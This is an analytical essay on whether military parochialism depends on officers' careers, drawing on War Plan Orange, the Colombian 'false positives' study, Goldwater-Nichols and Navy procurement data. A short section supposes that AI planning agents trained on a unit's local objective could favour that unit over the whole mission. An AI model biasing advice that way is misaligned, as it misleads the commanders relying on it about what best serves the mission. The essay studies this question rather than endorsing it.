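# Whether military parochialism requires human careers and promotion incentives

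## What the claim says and what would refute it

Military parochialism is the tendency of an armed service, or a branch within one, to favour the strategies, weapons and missions that enlarge its own part of the force. A common explanation is that officers have reason to argue for whatever makes their service grow, because their promotion, status and budget depend on it. If that explanation is complete, advisers without careers should not show this bias. The question has some practical importance because armed forces have begun to hand planning work to AI systems, which have no rank, pay or pension.

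American planning for a war with Japan is an example of military parochialism. In the 1930s, US Army and Navy officers repeatedly rewrote a joint plan, War Plan Orange, but could not agree on its aim. Navy planners wanted the fleet to fight its way west, taking Japanese-held islands as bases. Army planners came to prefer a defensive line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama, which would have left the fleet with little to do beyond patrolling. Three times between 1935 and early 1938, the two groups failed to agree on a text and submitted separate reports. A general and an admiral then wrote a compromise that kept the Navy's advance, without a timetable, and put the Army's line first in the order of work. In *Militarism*, the political scientist Van Evera (2001) points out that the Navy's strategy required large naval forces and the Army's required large ground forces. He describes many similar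 disputes in Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States in which each service backed the view that best justified its own size and wealth.

Each side's strategy matched its interests, but that alone does not show that self-interest drove either one. The Army had a good case on the facts. It estimated in 1928 that Japan could bring 300,000 men to the Philippines within a month, against an American garrison of about 11,000, and by the mid-1930s planners thought the fleet would need two or three years to arrive with reinforcements. In 1933 Brigadier General Stanley Embick, who commanded the defences of Corregidor in Manila Bay, urged withdrawal to the Alaska–Hawaii–Panama line, but Army planners in Washington rejected the proposal. By 1935 Embick headed the Army's War Plans Division and the Army had adopted his proposal. Service interest alone cannot explain the reversal, because the Army's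 interests were the same in both years.

### Parochialism, expertise and error

Parochialism here means that advice or doctrine consistently favors the interests of the adviser's own unit more than the shared mission justifies. Doctrine is an armed force's settled ideas about how to fight and with what forces. The unit may be a whole service, a branch of a service, or a single headquarters.

Under the clause about the shared mission, honest expertise does not count as parochialism. A submarine officer knows what submarines can do and will recommend them more often than a tank officer will. If a well-informed outsider from neither branch would recommend them just as often, the advice is sound, even if it benefits the submarine branch. Two experts may also disagree only because each knows things the other does not, and that disagreement should shrink once they share what they know. Whether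 an officer is sincere does not matter, because he can believe his own advice and still be biased toward his service.

The word "steady" excludes simple error. Van Evera reports that in the late 1950s Air Force intelligence estimated a larger "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, than Army and Navy intelligence did. A large gap supported the Air Force's budget claims, but any of the three staffs could have miscounted. If the estimates had fallen in random order, the Air Force's would have been highest one time in three, so this episode alone is weak evidence of a tilt. Three independent episodes with the same outcome would be much stronger evidence, because random ordering would produce that result only one time in 27. This calculation does not apply to Van Evera's long list of disputes, because he chose them to illustrate a pattern and they are not a random sample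 of service advice.

Two kinds of interest could explain a tilt, and people often confuse them. Organizational interest is what benefits the unit as a body (its budget, size, autonomy or prestige), whoever its members are. A career incentive is an officer's personal gain or loss in rank, pay, tenure or standing that depends on what he or she recommends or does. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, treat agencies and individuals as each having their own interests to preserve and promote. The two interests often coincide because, as Van Evera argues, a growing service has more senior posts to fill. They can also differ. An officer a month from retirement gains no promotion from his service's budget in ten years, yet he may argue for it as hard as ever. An ambitious officer under a cost-cutting minister may advance by recommending that his own service shrink.

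### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that careers explain parochialism can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest version is that careers contribute, so officers' advice favors their own service more strongly or more often when their prospects depend on that advice. A stronger version is that careers are sufficient, so officers' advice will favor their own service wherever their prospects depend on that service. The disputed version is that careers are necessary, so parochialism cannot arise without career stakes.

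The contribution claim would be refuted if officers' advice stayed just as parochial after their career stakes were removed. A single group of officers who have such stakes but give advice that is not parochial would refute the sufficiency claim. The early history of War Plan Orange offers a possible example. In 1924 the Army and Navy officers on the joint planning committee proposed putting all forces of both services under one commander, which neither service was ready to accept. When their superiors told them to remove the proposal, they refused, arguing that operations on such a scale could not rely on cooperation alone. They gave way only after a second, sharper order. These officers had careers in separate services, yet they recommended something that would have reduced the autonomy of both. The case counts against the sufficiency claim but does not quite refute it, because a defender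 could reply that serving on a joint committee gave them different stakes from their colleagues'.

Neither result would affect the necessity claim. Smoking causes most lung cancer, but people who have never smoked still get the disease. Careers could likewise account for most of the parochialism in every army to date while some other cause produced the rest. Proof that ambition distorts advice leaves the necessity claim open, but one clear case of parochialism without career stakes would refute it. Removing career stakes from a force would eliminate parochialism if the necessity claim is true, but would reduce it by an unknown amount if only the contribution claim is true.

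In a clear case, the advice must favor a service more than the mission justifies, and the adviser must have nothing personal at stake. The regard of colleagues counts as a personal stake because the definition of a career incentive includes standing. A retired officer who still argues for his old service does not clearly meet the second condition, since he may want his old friends' good opinion and decades of promotion may have shaped his views.

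Promotion can shape officers' views or fill posts with people who already hold them. An officer who expects a reward for praising bombers may praise them more. This is an incentive effect, a change in behaviour because the agent expects a reward or penalty. A promotion board that keeps advancing bomber enthusiasts will also fill the senior posts with them, even if no one has ever changed their advice to please it. This is a selection effect, a change in who or what holds a post because some types stay and others go, whatever they want. Only the incentive effect requires officers to care about their prospects. If selection alone produced a bias, that would show that parochialism doesn't require ambition, though a defender could still say that it required a promotion system. The clearest counterexamples would therefore involve no promotion system. One possible source is in-group favouritism,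 which means giving more to members of one's own group than to others solely because they are members.

A defender could also save the necessity claim by defining "career" to include every kind of reward, even the numerical feedback used to train an AI system. But that would make the claim uninteresting, because it would no longer predict that a force without ambitious officers avoids parochialism. A counterexample from AI systems would refute the claim that parochialism of any kind requires human careers, but refuting the narrower claim that human officers become parochial only through their careers would take evidence about people.

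### The matched comparison

Disputes about parochialism tend to stall because no one knows what the right advice would have been. A matched comparison avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers give the same problem to advisers who differ only in their unit, and check whether the advice differs. The advisers have the same mission, evidence and expertise, so none of these can explain a difference.

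Suppose two groups of equally qualified advisers read the same file on a Pacific war and divide the same budget. The Navy group gives ships 60 per cent on average and the Army group gives them 45. If the best share for the mission is 50 per cent, the Navy group is ten points too high and the Army group five points too low. If the best share is 60 per cent, the Navy group is right and the Army group is 15 points too low. Whatever the best share is, the two errors add up to at least 15 points. The comparison therefore shows that at least one group is biased, but without knowing the best share we can't tell which one, or whether both are.

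The reasoning is weaker if several budgets would serve the mission equally well, because each group could then choose the one it liked without doing any harm. The comparison is most informative on problems where a wrong choice does measurable harm. The researcher also has to repeat it often enough to rule out chance and check that each group leans toward its own unit, since two groups can differ without either favouring its own.

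To test the role of careers, the researcher runs the comparison again with the career stakes removed. If the gap stays at 15 points, the stakes contributed nothing. If it falls to five points, careers contribute to the gap but are not necessary for it. If it closes entirely, the claim that careers are necessary has passed one test.

History rarely supplies such a clean comparison. The Army and Navy planners of the 1930s belonged to different services, but they also differed in training, experience and duties. Comparisons within a single service come closer. Van Evera notes that during the Cold War, officers in the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command showed more interest than those in its Strategic Air Command in graduated deterrence, a strategy that called for large tactical air forces. These officers shared a service and much of their training, which makes honest differences in outlook a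 less likely explanation, though their daily work still differed. But they all had careers to consider, so the contrast is evidence of parochialism without showing whether parochialism requires careers.

### What the terms mean for AI systems

The matched comparison is much easier to arrange with AI systems, because a researcher can run the same system twice on the same problem and change only the sentence that names its unit. Most of these systems are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language-model agent is a language model set up to work on a task over many steps, with tools, memory or messages to other agents. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives the example of an agent running a scheduled search for a user.

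Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps to raise some measured quantity, called the training objective. A local objective measures one unit's results rather than the whole mission's. Developers might train an agent that plans flights for one transport wing to increase the tonnage that wing delivers, which is a local objective, or the supplies that reach the troops by any route. Training on the wing's tonnage could favour plans that take aircraft another wing would have used better, even though no one's promotion influenced the training.

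An evaluation metric is the score people use to compare finished systems and choose among them. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which an AI system drew up military plans in under a minute and human planners took about 19 minutes. The metric was viability, roughly whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and available forces, and the system scored 97 per cent against the humans' 48. The vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and the trial was part of a two-week sprint, so the result is weak evidence of performance in the field. For parochialism, the choice of metric matters more than these limitations, because a set of plans could score 100 per cent for viability and still give every mission to the same branch.

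A planning exercise at US Space Command in November 2025 came fairly close to a matched comparison. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the command divided the participants into four teams, gave them AI tools, and assigned each team a different viewpoint to plan from. One team treated Space Command as a supported command, meaning one that the rest of the force assists, and it produced the most options for such assistance. But that team was following instructions. The result would have suggested parochialism only if the organisers had asked every team for the plan that best served the whole force, and the options had still followed the assigned viewpoint.

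AI already does a good deal of military staff work, but a force run by AI is still only a projection. In May 2026 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents, and that Maven Smart System, which commanders use to identify targets and coordinate strikes, had over 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By September, more than two million people were using GenAI.mil each week, according to Graham (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system does not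 select or strike targets on its own, and commanders make every decision. Army Cyber Command is mapping out an entire cyber protection team of agents, but its commander said in October that a human was still in the loop for all of their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against concluding that a whole system is autonomous because some of its functions are, and the warning applies even more strongly to an army. Even the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes, will be a four-star headquarters with a human commander, whom the Pentagon plans to nominate by January 2027. The target date for its first operations is October 2027, according to Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term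 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

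## How promotion and career stakes make officers parochial

Van Evera's account of how careers could make officers parochial begins with the job market. A government lawyer can move to a private firm, but most of what a submarine officer knows is useful to only one employer. Van Evera calls an occupation with many buyers for its skills a profession, and one with a single buyer an establishment. People in an establishment have more reason to defend their employer because they do well or badly along with it. Officers who find civilian work often find it with defence companies, which also depend on a well-funded military.

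Competition for promotion adds to the pressure. Few officers reach the top commands, and most have to retire in middle age. Unlike members of an organisation that promotes people quickly and rarely dismisses them, officers can't count on advancing if their service doesn't grow. A growing service needs more colonels and generals, and it fills some of the new posts with officers it would otherwise have retired. Van Evera concludes that officers will support policies, and views of the outside world, that justify a larger force.

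The same fears make officers resist innovation. New weapons and methods shift power and jobs within a service, and people who can't easily change employer have the most to lose. Armed forces also face demands for change unusually often, because technology and enemies keep changing. Van Evera's examples include the Royal Air Force, whose Air Staff tried to stop production of Spitfires and Hurricanes as late as May 1940, shortly before those fighters won the Battle of Britain. The US Navy also resisted moving money from battleships to aircraft carriers between the world wars.

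These cases show resistance, but they don't show that careers caused it. An air marshal who sincerely believed that bombers would decide the war would have opposed the fighters whatever his career prospects. Stephen Rosen, a political scientist who studies military innovation, offers an explanation that doesn't involve ambition. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes his remark that military organizations struggle to change because "they are designed not to change." A bureaucracy exists to perform established tasks uniformly and regularly, so a new task disrupts it even if nobody's job is at risk.

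Van Evera cites Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two former Pentagon analysts, who reported in 1971 that in every year since the Second World War, the US military had requested budgets 25 to 35 per cent larger than the President and Congress judged adequate. One high-ranking officer told them, "I'll ask for all I think I can get." Enthoven and Smith blamed pressure from the thousands of officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services. Those officers' chances of promotion, they wrote, "vary directly with the expansion or contraction of their parent Service."

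The figure fits the career explanation, but it fits others too. Any agency that expects cuts has reason to ask for more than it needs, and the figure includes no comparison with agencies whose staff have secure jobs. Enthoven and Smith also say the officers were badly placed to weigh military needs against the rest of society's, because they had spent their lives in the military and mixed mainly with other officers. That would inflate their requests even if promotion had nothing to do with the budget. The figure also covers the military as a whole, so it can't show whether each service favoured itself over the others.

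Van Evera's account does not connect what benefits officers as a group to what benefits any one of them. A single colonel's memo will hardly change the size of his service. If the service grows, the new posts will go to many people, including officers who never argued for growth. An ambitious colonel therefore gains little by arguing for growth unless his superiors reward him for it. The career explanation is strongest where a service's own senior officers control promotion and prefer people who argue for the service.

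Drake (2025), a US Marine colonel, argues in *Military Bureaucracy and Decision-Making* that most military decisions make sense if everyone in the chain of command is trying, consciously or not, to raise their own status and reputation. This motive doesn't depend on growth. He acknowledges that he has not tested the theory rigorously, but reports as anecdotal support that nearly all the service members he discussed it with agreed at once. The theory is also hard to refute, because seeking status could lead an officer to argue for his own service, to win his colleagues' regard, or against it, to gain a reputation for independence.

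### Tocqueville's argument that officers want war

As early as 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville argued that officers favour war because they want promotion, and promotions come when the army grows, as it does in wartime. The argument became popular after the First World War, when many observers thought Europe's militaries had helped to cause the war.

Van Evera also thinks that officers gain from growth, but he rejects Tocqueville's conclusion for two reasons. He finds no evidence that militaries profit from war as organizations, or believe that they do. A tsarist officer complained that war "spoils the armies", and US naval officers thought the Civil War had "ruined the navy". He also finds no clear evidence that officers in most countries are more eager for war than civilians. Israeli officers were more eager than their civilian leaders in 1956 and 1967. But Germany's generals were much more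 reluctant than the Nazi leadership before the Second World War, and Marshal Mannerheim tried to hold Finland's civilian leaders back from war in 1939. Since 1945, US officers have been no more hawkish than US civilians.

Neither reason settles the matter. The point about profit concerns the army as a whole, but Tocqueville's argument is about individual officers, who can win promotion even in a war that ruins their army. On hawkishness, Van Evera calls his count "back-of-the-envelope", and he sets aside several militaries that pressed civilians for war, including those of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia and Turkey before 1914, and Japan before 1941. He does so because they may have come to believe their own propaganda, in which case they had no innate wish for war. He may be right, but this removes the cases that best fit Tocqueville's argument.

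Even with those cases restored, the record is mixed, which counts against the claim that career stakes are sufficient. German and Finnish commanders, like officers elsewhere, stood to gain promotions from a larger wartime army, yet they advised against war. Fear of defeat or an honest view of the national interest can outweigh a career motive. Van Evera holds that militaries want governments to buy force but have no special wish to see it used. If he is right, a career motive should show up more clearly in advice about budgets and weapons than in advice about whether to fight.

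### When a career stake changes advice

An example with invented numbers shows how large a career stake has to be before it changes an officer's advice. The officer must recommend either his own service's option, which is worth 60 points to the mission, or a rival service's, which is worth 70. He values a promotion at 100 points, and his chance of getting it is 0.35 if he recommends his own service's option and 0.20 if he recommends the rival's.

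| Recommendation | Value to the mission | Expected value of promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own service's option | 60 | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 95 |
| Rival service's option | 70 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 90 |

Suppose an officer rates his own service's option at 60 points for the mission and a rival service's option at 70, but recommending his own service's option gives him a career gain worth 15 points. He recommends his own service's option, because the career gain outweighs the mission loss of 10 points. If promotion no longer depends on his advice, he recommends the rival's option.

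The officer recommends the worse option for the mission whenever

Δp × V > w × L

Here Δp is the increase in his chance of promotion, V is what the promotion is worth to him, L is the loss to the mission, and w is the weight he gives that loss compared with his own gain. In the example w is 1. An officer who cared twice as much about the mission would count the loss as 20 points and give honest advice. The original officer would also give honest advice if the rival's option were worth 80 points, because the loss would then be 20. A moderate career stake therefore changes an officer's advice only when the options are close in value. A historian who looked only at decisions where one option was plainly better could miss the effect.

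An officer about to retire has no promotion to win, so V should be zero and his advice should be honest, unless he hopes for a second career. In *Careerism*, an angry essay about the Pentagon, Wilson (2011) points to the many retired officers on the boards of big defence contractors. If such a job depends on an officer's record of support for certain weapons, he still has a career stake until he retires. The advice of retiring officers is therefore a weaker test of the career explanation than it first appears.

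The example also assumes that the officer knows what each option is worth. Suppose he honestly but wrongly scores his own service's option at 75. He will then recommend it even with no career stake, and uncertainty, identity or attention could each cause that mistake. The calculation shows that a career stake can be enough to bias advice under some conditions, but it can't show that one is necessary.

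### Changing officers' advice and choosing the officers

Promotion boards can also tilt a service's advice through selection, even if no officer makes this calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 100 majors and half of them sincerely favour bombers. The board promotes 15 of the 50 bomber enthusiasts and five of the other 50, so enthusiasts make up 75 per cent of the 20 officers promoted. If the next board again promotes enthusiasts at three times the rate of the others, their share rises to 90 per cent.

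Reform would change this selection effect more slowly than an incentive effect. Officers who praise bombers in the hope of promotion can stop as soon as they learn that the reward has gone. But if the board has filled the senior posts with officers who believe in bombers, ending the reward changes nothing at first, because those officers keep their posts and their beliefs. Their advice will change only as other officers replace them.

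Critics of the US military describe both incentive and selection effects. Bacevich, in *Progressivism, Professionalism, and Reform*, written in 1979 when he was an Army captain, describes an incentive. The Army pushed out officers who failed to move up, and one less-than-spectacular report could mark a man as second-rate, so officers who feared exclusion paid close attention to whatever the Army appeared to want. Wilson describes selection. He claims that bureaucracies promote people who have avoided mistakes and controversy. An Army War College study, summarised in AUSA's *Promotion Policies Stagnant, Study Says*, found an unspoken preference for "control, obedience, and adherence to traditional practices" in the Army's promotion and career policies. Boards could favour traditional officers, and since the study found that officers widely understood this preference, others could learn to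 act like them.

Selection can begin before the first promotion. Van Evera cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who suggested that people inclined to use force are more likely to choose a military career, and that training and promotion then reinforce martial virtues. If Brodie is right, part of an armed force's outlook comes from who joins, and changing the promotion rules would not remove it. None of these writers measures how much of the bias comes from incentives and how much from selection. Wilson offers opinion and anecdotes without data, and Bacevich argues mainly from his knowledge of the Army.

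Rosen's account of innovation gives promotion a more constructive role. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), he found that substantial change occurs when senior officers both redefine how their service will fight and create paths to promotion for young officers who follow the new idea. Without those paths, young officers who take up the new methods risk ending their careers as specialists in something their seniors don't value.

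Such a path could work through either effect. An ambitious lieutenant who sees carrier pilots becoming admirals has a reason to become one. Another lieutenant, who would have chosen carriers anyway, can now stay in the Navy long enough to help decide which ships it buys. The slow pace of change suggests that selection matters a good deal. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) reports Rosen's view that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime, depends on protected space and long-term careers for "mavericks", and often takes decades. Incentives could change what a colonel writes in a memo within a month, but lieutenants need 20 years or more to reach the senior ranks. The time it takes to develop new weapons could also explain some of the delay.

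One of Rosen's findings fits poorly with Van Evera's account. If officers resist innovation because it threatens their careers, they should resist most when budgets are falling and their careers are least secure. But according to a review of Rosen's *Winning the Next War* quoted on De Gruyter Brill's website, innovation is no harder in times of austerity than in better times. This is only a rough test, since a shrinking budget may threaten some branches and leave others safe, but it gives some reason to doubt that career fears are the main obstacle to change.

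Giving innovators a path to promotion replaces one favoured group with another, or adds a new one, without making the service impartial. Once carrier pilots become admirals, they have a branch of their own to defend, and they may defend it just as the battleship admirals defended theirs. Rosen's account shows that control over promotion can change which doctrine a service prefers, but not that any promotion system would make officers weigh all doctrines fairly.

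### False positives in Colombia

A study of the Colombian army offers better evidence that career stakes change what officers do. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army began to reward soldiers with money, holidays, medals and promotions for killing guerrillas. Soldiers responded in part by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these murders "false positives". The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has said there may have been as many as 5,000 victims.

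*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) uses the Colombian army's growth to compare commanders with different career stakes. Between 2002 and the end of the decade, the military grew from about 160,000 to about 430,000 soldiers. It didn't have enough generals for all its new brigades, so it put colonels in charge of some. These colonels were competing for promotion to general, a step the generals had already taken. It is the hardest promotion in a Colombian officer's career and requires 28 years' service and the approval of Congress. Colonels and generals did the same job under the same reward scheme, but the colonels had more to gain from a high count.

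The researchers began with a model in which an officer divides his effort between killing guerrillas and killing civilians. In simplified form, the score his superiors see is

reported result = T + α × F

T is the number of guerrillas killed and F the number of civilians killed. α, between 0 and 1, measures how easily an officer can pass off civilians as guerrillas, and it is higher where courts are weak. A larger reward for a high score leads officers to put more effort into raising it, especially if their careers depend on it. The model therefore predicts that false positives will rise most under colonels and where courts are weak. It doesn't predict that killings of real guerrillas must also rise more where courts are weak. If the civilian deaths were accidents in a more intense war, both kinds of killing should rise together, so the researchers could use this difference to distinguish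 deliberate murder from accidents.

They tested these predictions in 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records of killings from a Jesuit research centre. They calculated the share of brigades under colonels for each municipality and checked whether false positives rose more during the reward period, 2003 to 2008, where that share was higher. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between municipalities, changes affecting the whole country, and local conditions such as poverty and earlier guerrilla attacks.

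The average municipality had 0.010 incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 during the reward period and 0.007 afterwards. The rise was larger where colonels held more of the commands and where courts were weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if generals had commanded every brigade, there would have been about 7 per cent fewer incidents and 6 per cent fewer deaths, or roughly 72 of the 1,181 deaths in their data. The number of real guerrillas killed would have fallen by only about 2 per cent.

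The gap between colonels and generals disappeared after 2008, when the government withdrew the rewards, even though the average share of brigades under colonels doubled from 22 to 44 per cent. If colonels had simply been less experienced or worse at controlling their troops, the gap should have continued for as long as they commanded brigades. The rapid change also looks more like an effect of incentives than of selection, since officers who believed in high body counts would have remained in their posts. But the government also dismissed senior officers and opened investigations at that time, so the end of the rewards was not the only change.

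One brigade fits the same pattern. According to a subordinate's confession, the colonel who commanded it set targets for killings and wanted his brigade to top the national list. A general later took over and investigated the unit, and the number of reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

The statistical evidence on colonels is suggestive but not strong. The researchers don't claim their estimates are causal. They knew where each killing took place, but not which brigade was responsible. Only 13 of the 158 commanders had led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few to compare the same man's conduct at both ranks. When the researchers removed the controls for local conditions, the colonel effect was usually smaller and no longer statistically significant. It also shrank by 30 to 50 per cent when they allowed each municipality its own long-term trend. Because colonels led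 almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004, the result depends mainly on the later years.

The effect of 6 or 7 per cent measures only the difference between stronger and weaker career stakes. Generals could still hope for higher rank, and soldiers under both kinds of commander could earn holidays and money, so personal incentives were also present in the remaining killings. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reward scheme as a whole may have mattered much more than who commanded each brigade.

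The study is only indirect evidence about parochialism, because the killings were fraud and murder rather than biased advice about doctrine. The colonels made their own brigades' results look better while harming the mission, and the study found no clear improvement in security where colonels held more of the commands. This supports the claim that career stakes contribute to self-serving conduct, but it doesn't test whether they are necessary, because every commander had them.

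### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

The United States has tried to use career stakes against parochialism. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 tied promotion to general or admiral to experience in a joint post, where officers from several services work together. In the worked example, such a rule would help if it narrowed the gap between 0.20 and 0.35, so that an officer lost less by recommending the rival service's option. The Act also required joint education and joint doctrine, and made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the President's principal military adviser.

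Twelve years later, parochialism persisted among future military leaders, according to *Leadership and Parochialism* (Bash, 1999). Bash, an Air Force colonel, based this conclusion on a survey of the 1998 classes at the war colleges, which train officers likely to reach senior command. About 36 per cent of their graduates become generals or admirals. The survey found large differences between the services in officers' attitudes to the use of force. It also suggested that joint education and experience might not reduce parochialism.

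That result fits poorly with the career explanation, but it doesn't refute it. The Act may have changed officers' stakes less than its supporters hoped. A joint post lasts only a few years, after which most officers return to their own service, and each service still runs its own promotion boards. An officer could satisfy the rule by serving in a joint post and continue to please the superiors who would decide his future. If so, the survey shows what happens when career stakes change a little, but it doesn't show what would happen without them.

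Bash traces the bias to officers' early years in uniform and doubts that later joint experience can undo attitudes formed then. Most of the students he describes would have joined before 1986, so the Act took effect partway through their careers. On this view, their bias could by then persist without career incentives, although earlier rewards might have helped create it.

Without similar results from before 1986, the survey can't show whether parochialism had fallen from a higher level. Officers with joint experience may have differed from the others before they took joint posts. Differences in attitude between services might also partly reflect expertise rather than parochialism. A matched comparison would have helped to rule that out.

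Bash's other evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War and the 1989 invasion of Panama. In the Gulf, an Air Force general complained that the Marines had kept two-thirds of their aircraft to support ground fighting that was not about to happen. A Navy liaison officer thought the Air Force had deployed every possible part of its force partly to prepare for budget battles in Congress. Each complaint is weak evidence on its own because it came from a member of a competing service. Bash also notes that senior officers had spent little of their careers under the new rules by then, so the war was not a fair test of the Act.

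In Panama, Chairman Colin Powell, an Army general, backed a plan that relied mainly on Army troops. The head of the Marine Corps objected that it left out Marine forces suited to the operation. The head of the Navy thought the planned parachute drop was risky and unnecessary, and suspected that its main purpose was to let thousands of soldiers earn combat jump wings, a badge for parachuting into battle. Powell went ahead and told the President that all the chiefs fully agreed. Bash sees this as a danger in the Act itself, because a Chairman with sole responsibility for advising the President can pass on his own service's bias unchallenged.

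If Powell's plan did favour the Army too much, he probably wasn't seeking promotion, because he already held the highest post in the US armed forces. He could still have wanted a second term as Chairman or the good opinion of his Army colleagues, and both are career incentives. The plan may also have been sound, since the operation succeeded and the chiefs who objected to it had their own services' interests to advance.

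## Parochial judgement that careers do not explain

If officers favoured their service only to advance their careers, they would stop when favouring it put their careers at risk. In October 1949 the US Navy's most senior officer defended his service before Congress against the wishes of his civilian superiors, and he lost his post two weeks later.

### The Revolt of the Admirals

The dispute grew out of different lessons from the Second World War. The Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force in 1947, believed that long-range bombing had won the war and wanted control of all military aircraft. The Navy had relied on aircraft carriers in the Pacific and wanted larger ones, whose planes might carry atomic bombs. President Truman was cutting defence spending, so the carriers had to compete for money with the Air Force's new B-36 bomber. According to the Naval History and Heritage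 Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, the new Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, cancelled the first of the large carriers in April 1949 without consulting the Navy's leaders, and the Secretary of the Navy resigned.

Congress then held hearings on the B-36 and the services' roles. The new Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told naval leaders to moderate their criticism of the Air Force and ordered officers to express their views through official channels. When Captain John Crommelin, a naval aviator, held a second unauthorised press conference, Matthews suspended him. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Chief of Naval Operations, could therefore see the risk of speaking out when he testified on 13 October. He defended the Navy's role in national strategy and attacked both the budget cuts and the cancellation of the carrier. On 27 October Matthews and Johnson got Truman's approval to transfer him.

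Denfeld had an obvious career reason to stay silent. He already held the Navy's highest post, so testifying could not win him a promotion there and could easily lose him his job. Carriers weren't his specialty either. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, describes him as a destroyer officer and personnel specialist. But Rhodes also cites reports that Denfeld won the top job in 1947 by making a deal with leading naval aviators, so he may have owed them his support.

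A defender of the career explanation can reply that Denfeld still had standing to lose if he sided with Matthews. Naval officers in the hearing room sometimes laughed at Matthews's testimony, and they would hardly have admired a chief who agreed with him. Loyalty to the Navy didn't always end a career. Captain Arleigh Burke, who ran the office that prepared the Navy's arguments against merging the services, later became Chief of Naval Operations himself. The Navy's budget was also at stake, and perhaps its control of its own aircraft.

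The point about standing is fair, so Denfeld's case doesn't refute the necessity claim. But anyone who makes it must accept that an officer may sacrifice promotion and tenure, the stakes that a government can most easily change, to defend his service. The necessity claim is then only that parochialism requires a wish for colleagues' respect, which no reform of promotion boards would remove. The point about the budget weakens the claim even more, because a larger Navy budget would have brought Denfeld little once he had left office. If he spoke up for the sake of the budget, he was serving an organizational interest.

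Denfeld's testimony may not have been parochial. The Korean War began eight months later, and naval aircraft provided most of the support for ground troops in its early days. The Naval History and Heritage Command concludes that the war proved the Navy right about carriers. That is the Navy's own history office, so it is not neutral, but the Navy's case clearly had some merit. The episode is therefore better evidence that officers will risk their careers for their service than that their advice was biased.

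### Navy chiefs and the forces they bought

Rhodes tested parochialism using budgets and ships rather than a single dramatic episode. He started from political scientist Graham Allison's bureaucratic politics model, which treats government policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials who each see the national interest from their own post. If the model is right, knowing which officials have power and which organisations they come from should help predict what a government does.

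The US Navy should be an easy place to find such an effect. Its officers belong to rival branches, which Rhodes calls "unions", chiefly aviation, surface ships and submarines. The Chief of Naval Operations has had great influence over what the Navy buys. John Lehman, a former Navy secretary, wrote that Admiral Carlisle Trost, a submariner, arranged for 80 per cent of eligible submariners to become captains, compared with about 50 per cent of aviators and surface officers. A chief who favoured his own branch in promotions might also be expected to favour it when buying weapons.

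Rhodes looked for that in three sets of data. He measured the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft from 1956 to 1988, the types of ships in each year's building programme from 1953 to 1988, and yearly changes in the make-up of the fleet from 1950 to 1986. He left missile submarines out of the fleet figures because the president and his senior advisers, with Congress, decided how many of those to have. His model for aircraft spending had roughly this form:

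aircraft share = a + b × aviator + c × submariner + d × war + e × time

"Aviator" equals 1 in years when an aviator was chief and 0 otherwise, and "submariner" works the same way. b therefore measures how much larger aircraft's share of the budget was under an aviator than under a surface officer, after allowing for wars and long-term trends. Bureaucratic politics predicts that b will be positive.

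Rhodes found no statistically significant effect of the chief's branch on the aircraft share, which declined over the period. The ship data didn't support the prediction either. Submariner chiefs bought fewer surface warships but not significantly more submarines, and the estimates pointed slightly towards fewer submarines. The submariners' record is hard to interpret, however, because they held the post only after Admiral Hyman Rickover retired. He had run the nuclear propulsion programme and was a powerful advocate of submarines.

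Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, admitted to favouring ships over aircraft, writing that he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation under his three predecessors. Rhodes found that aircraft received 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under those predecessors, a difference well within normal variation. The share was 31.6 per cent under the last of the three, so it rose when Zumwalt took over.

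These results fit poorly with the career explanation, and just as poorly with one based on organizational interest, because both predict that a branch will gain when one of its own runs the Navy. Nor are they evidence of parochialism without careers, since Rhodes found little sign that the chiefs' branches mattered. The main lesson is that officers' stories about rivalry, and even their confessions, do not prove that it changed what the service bought.

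The test also has less power than its three decades of data suggest. The budget data cover only about ten chiefs, so one unusual chief could hide a real effect. Civilian leaders sometimes chose a chief to offset the influence of another branch, and Zumwalt reported that he got the job partly because he wasn't an aviator. The data also record what the Navy bought rather than what the chiefs recommended, so they would not show biased advice that the Navy secretary or Congress overruled.

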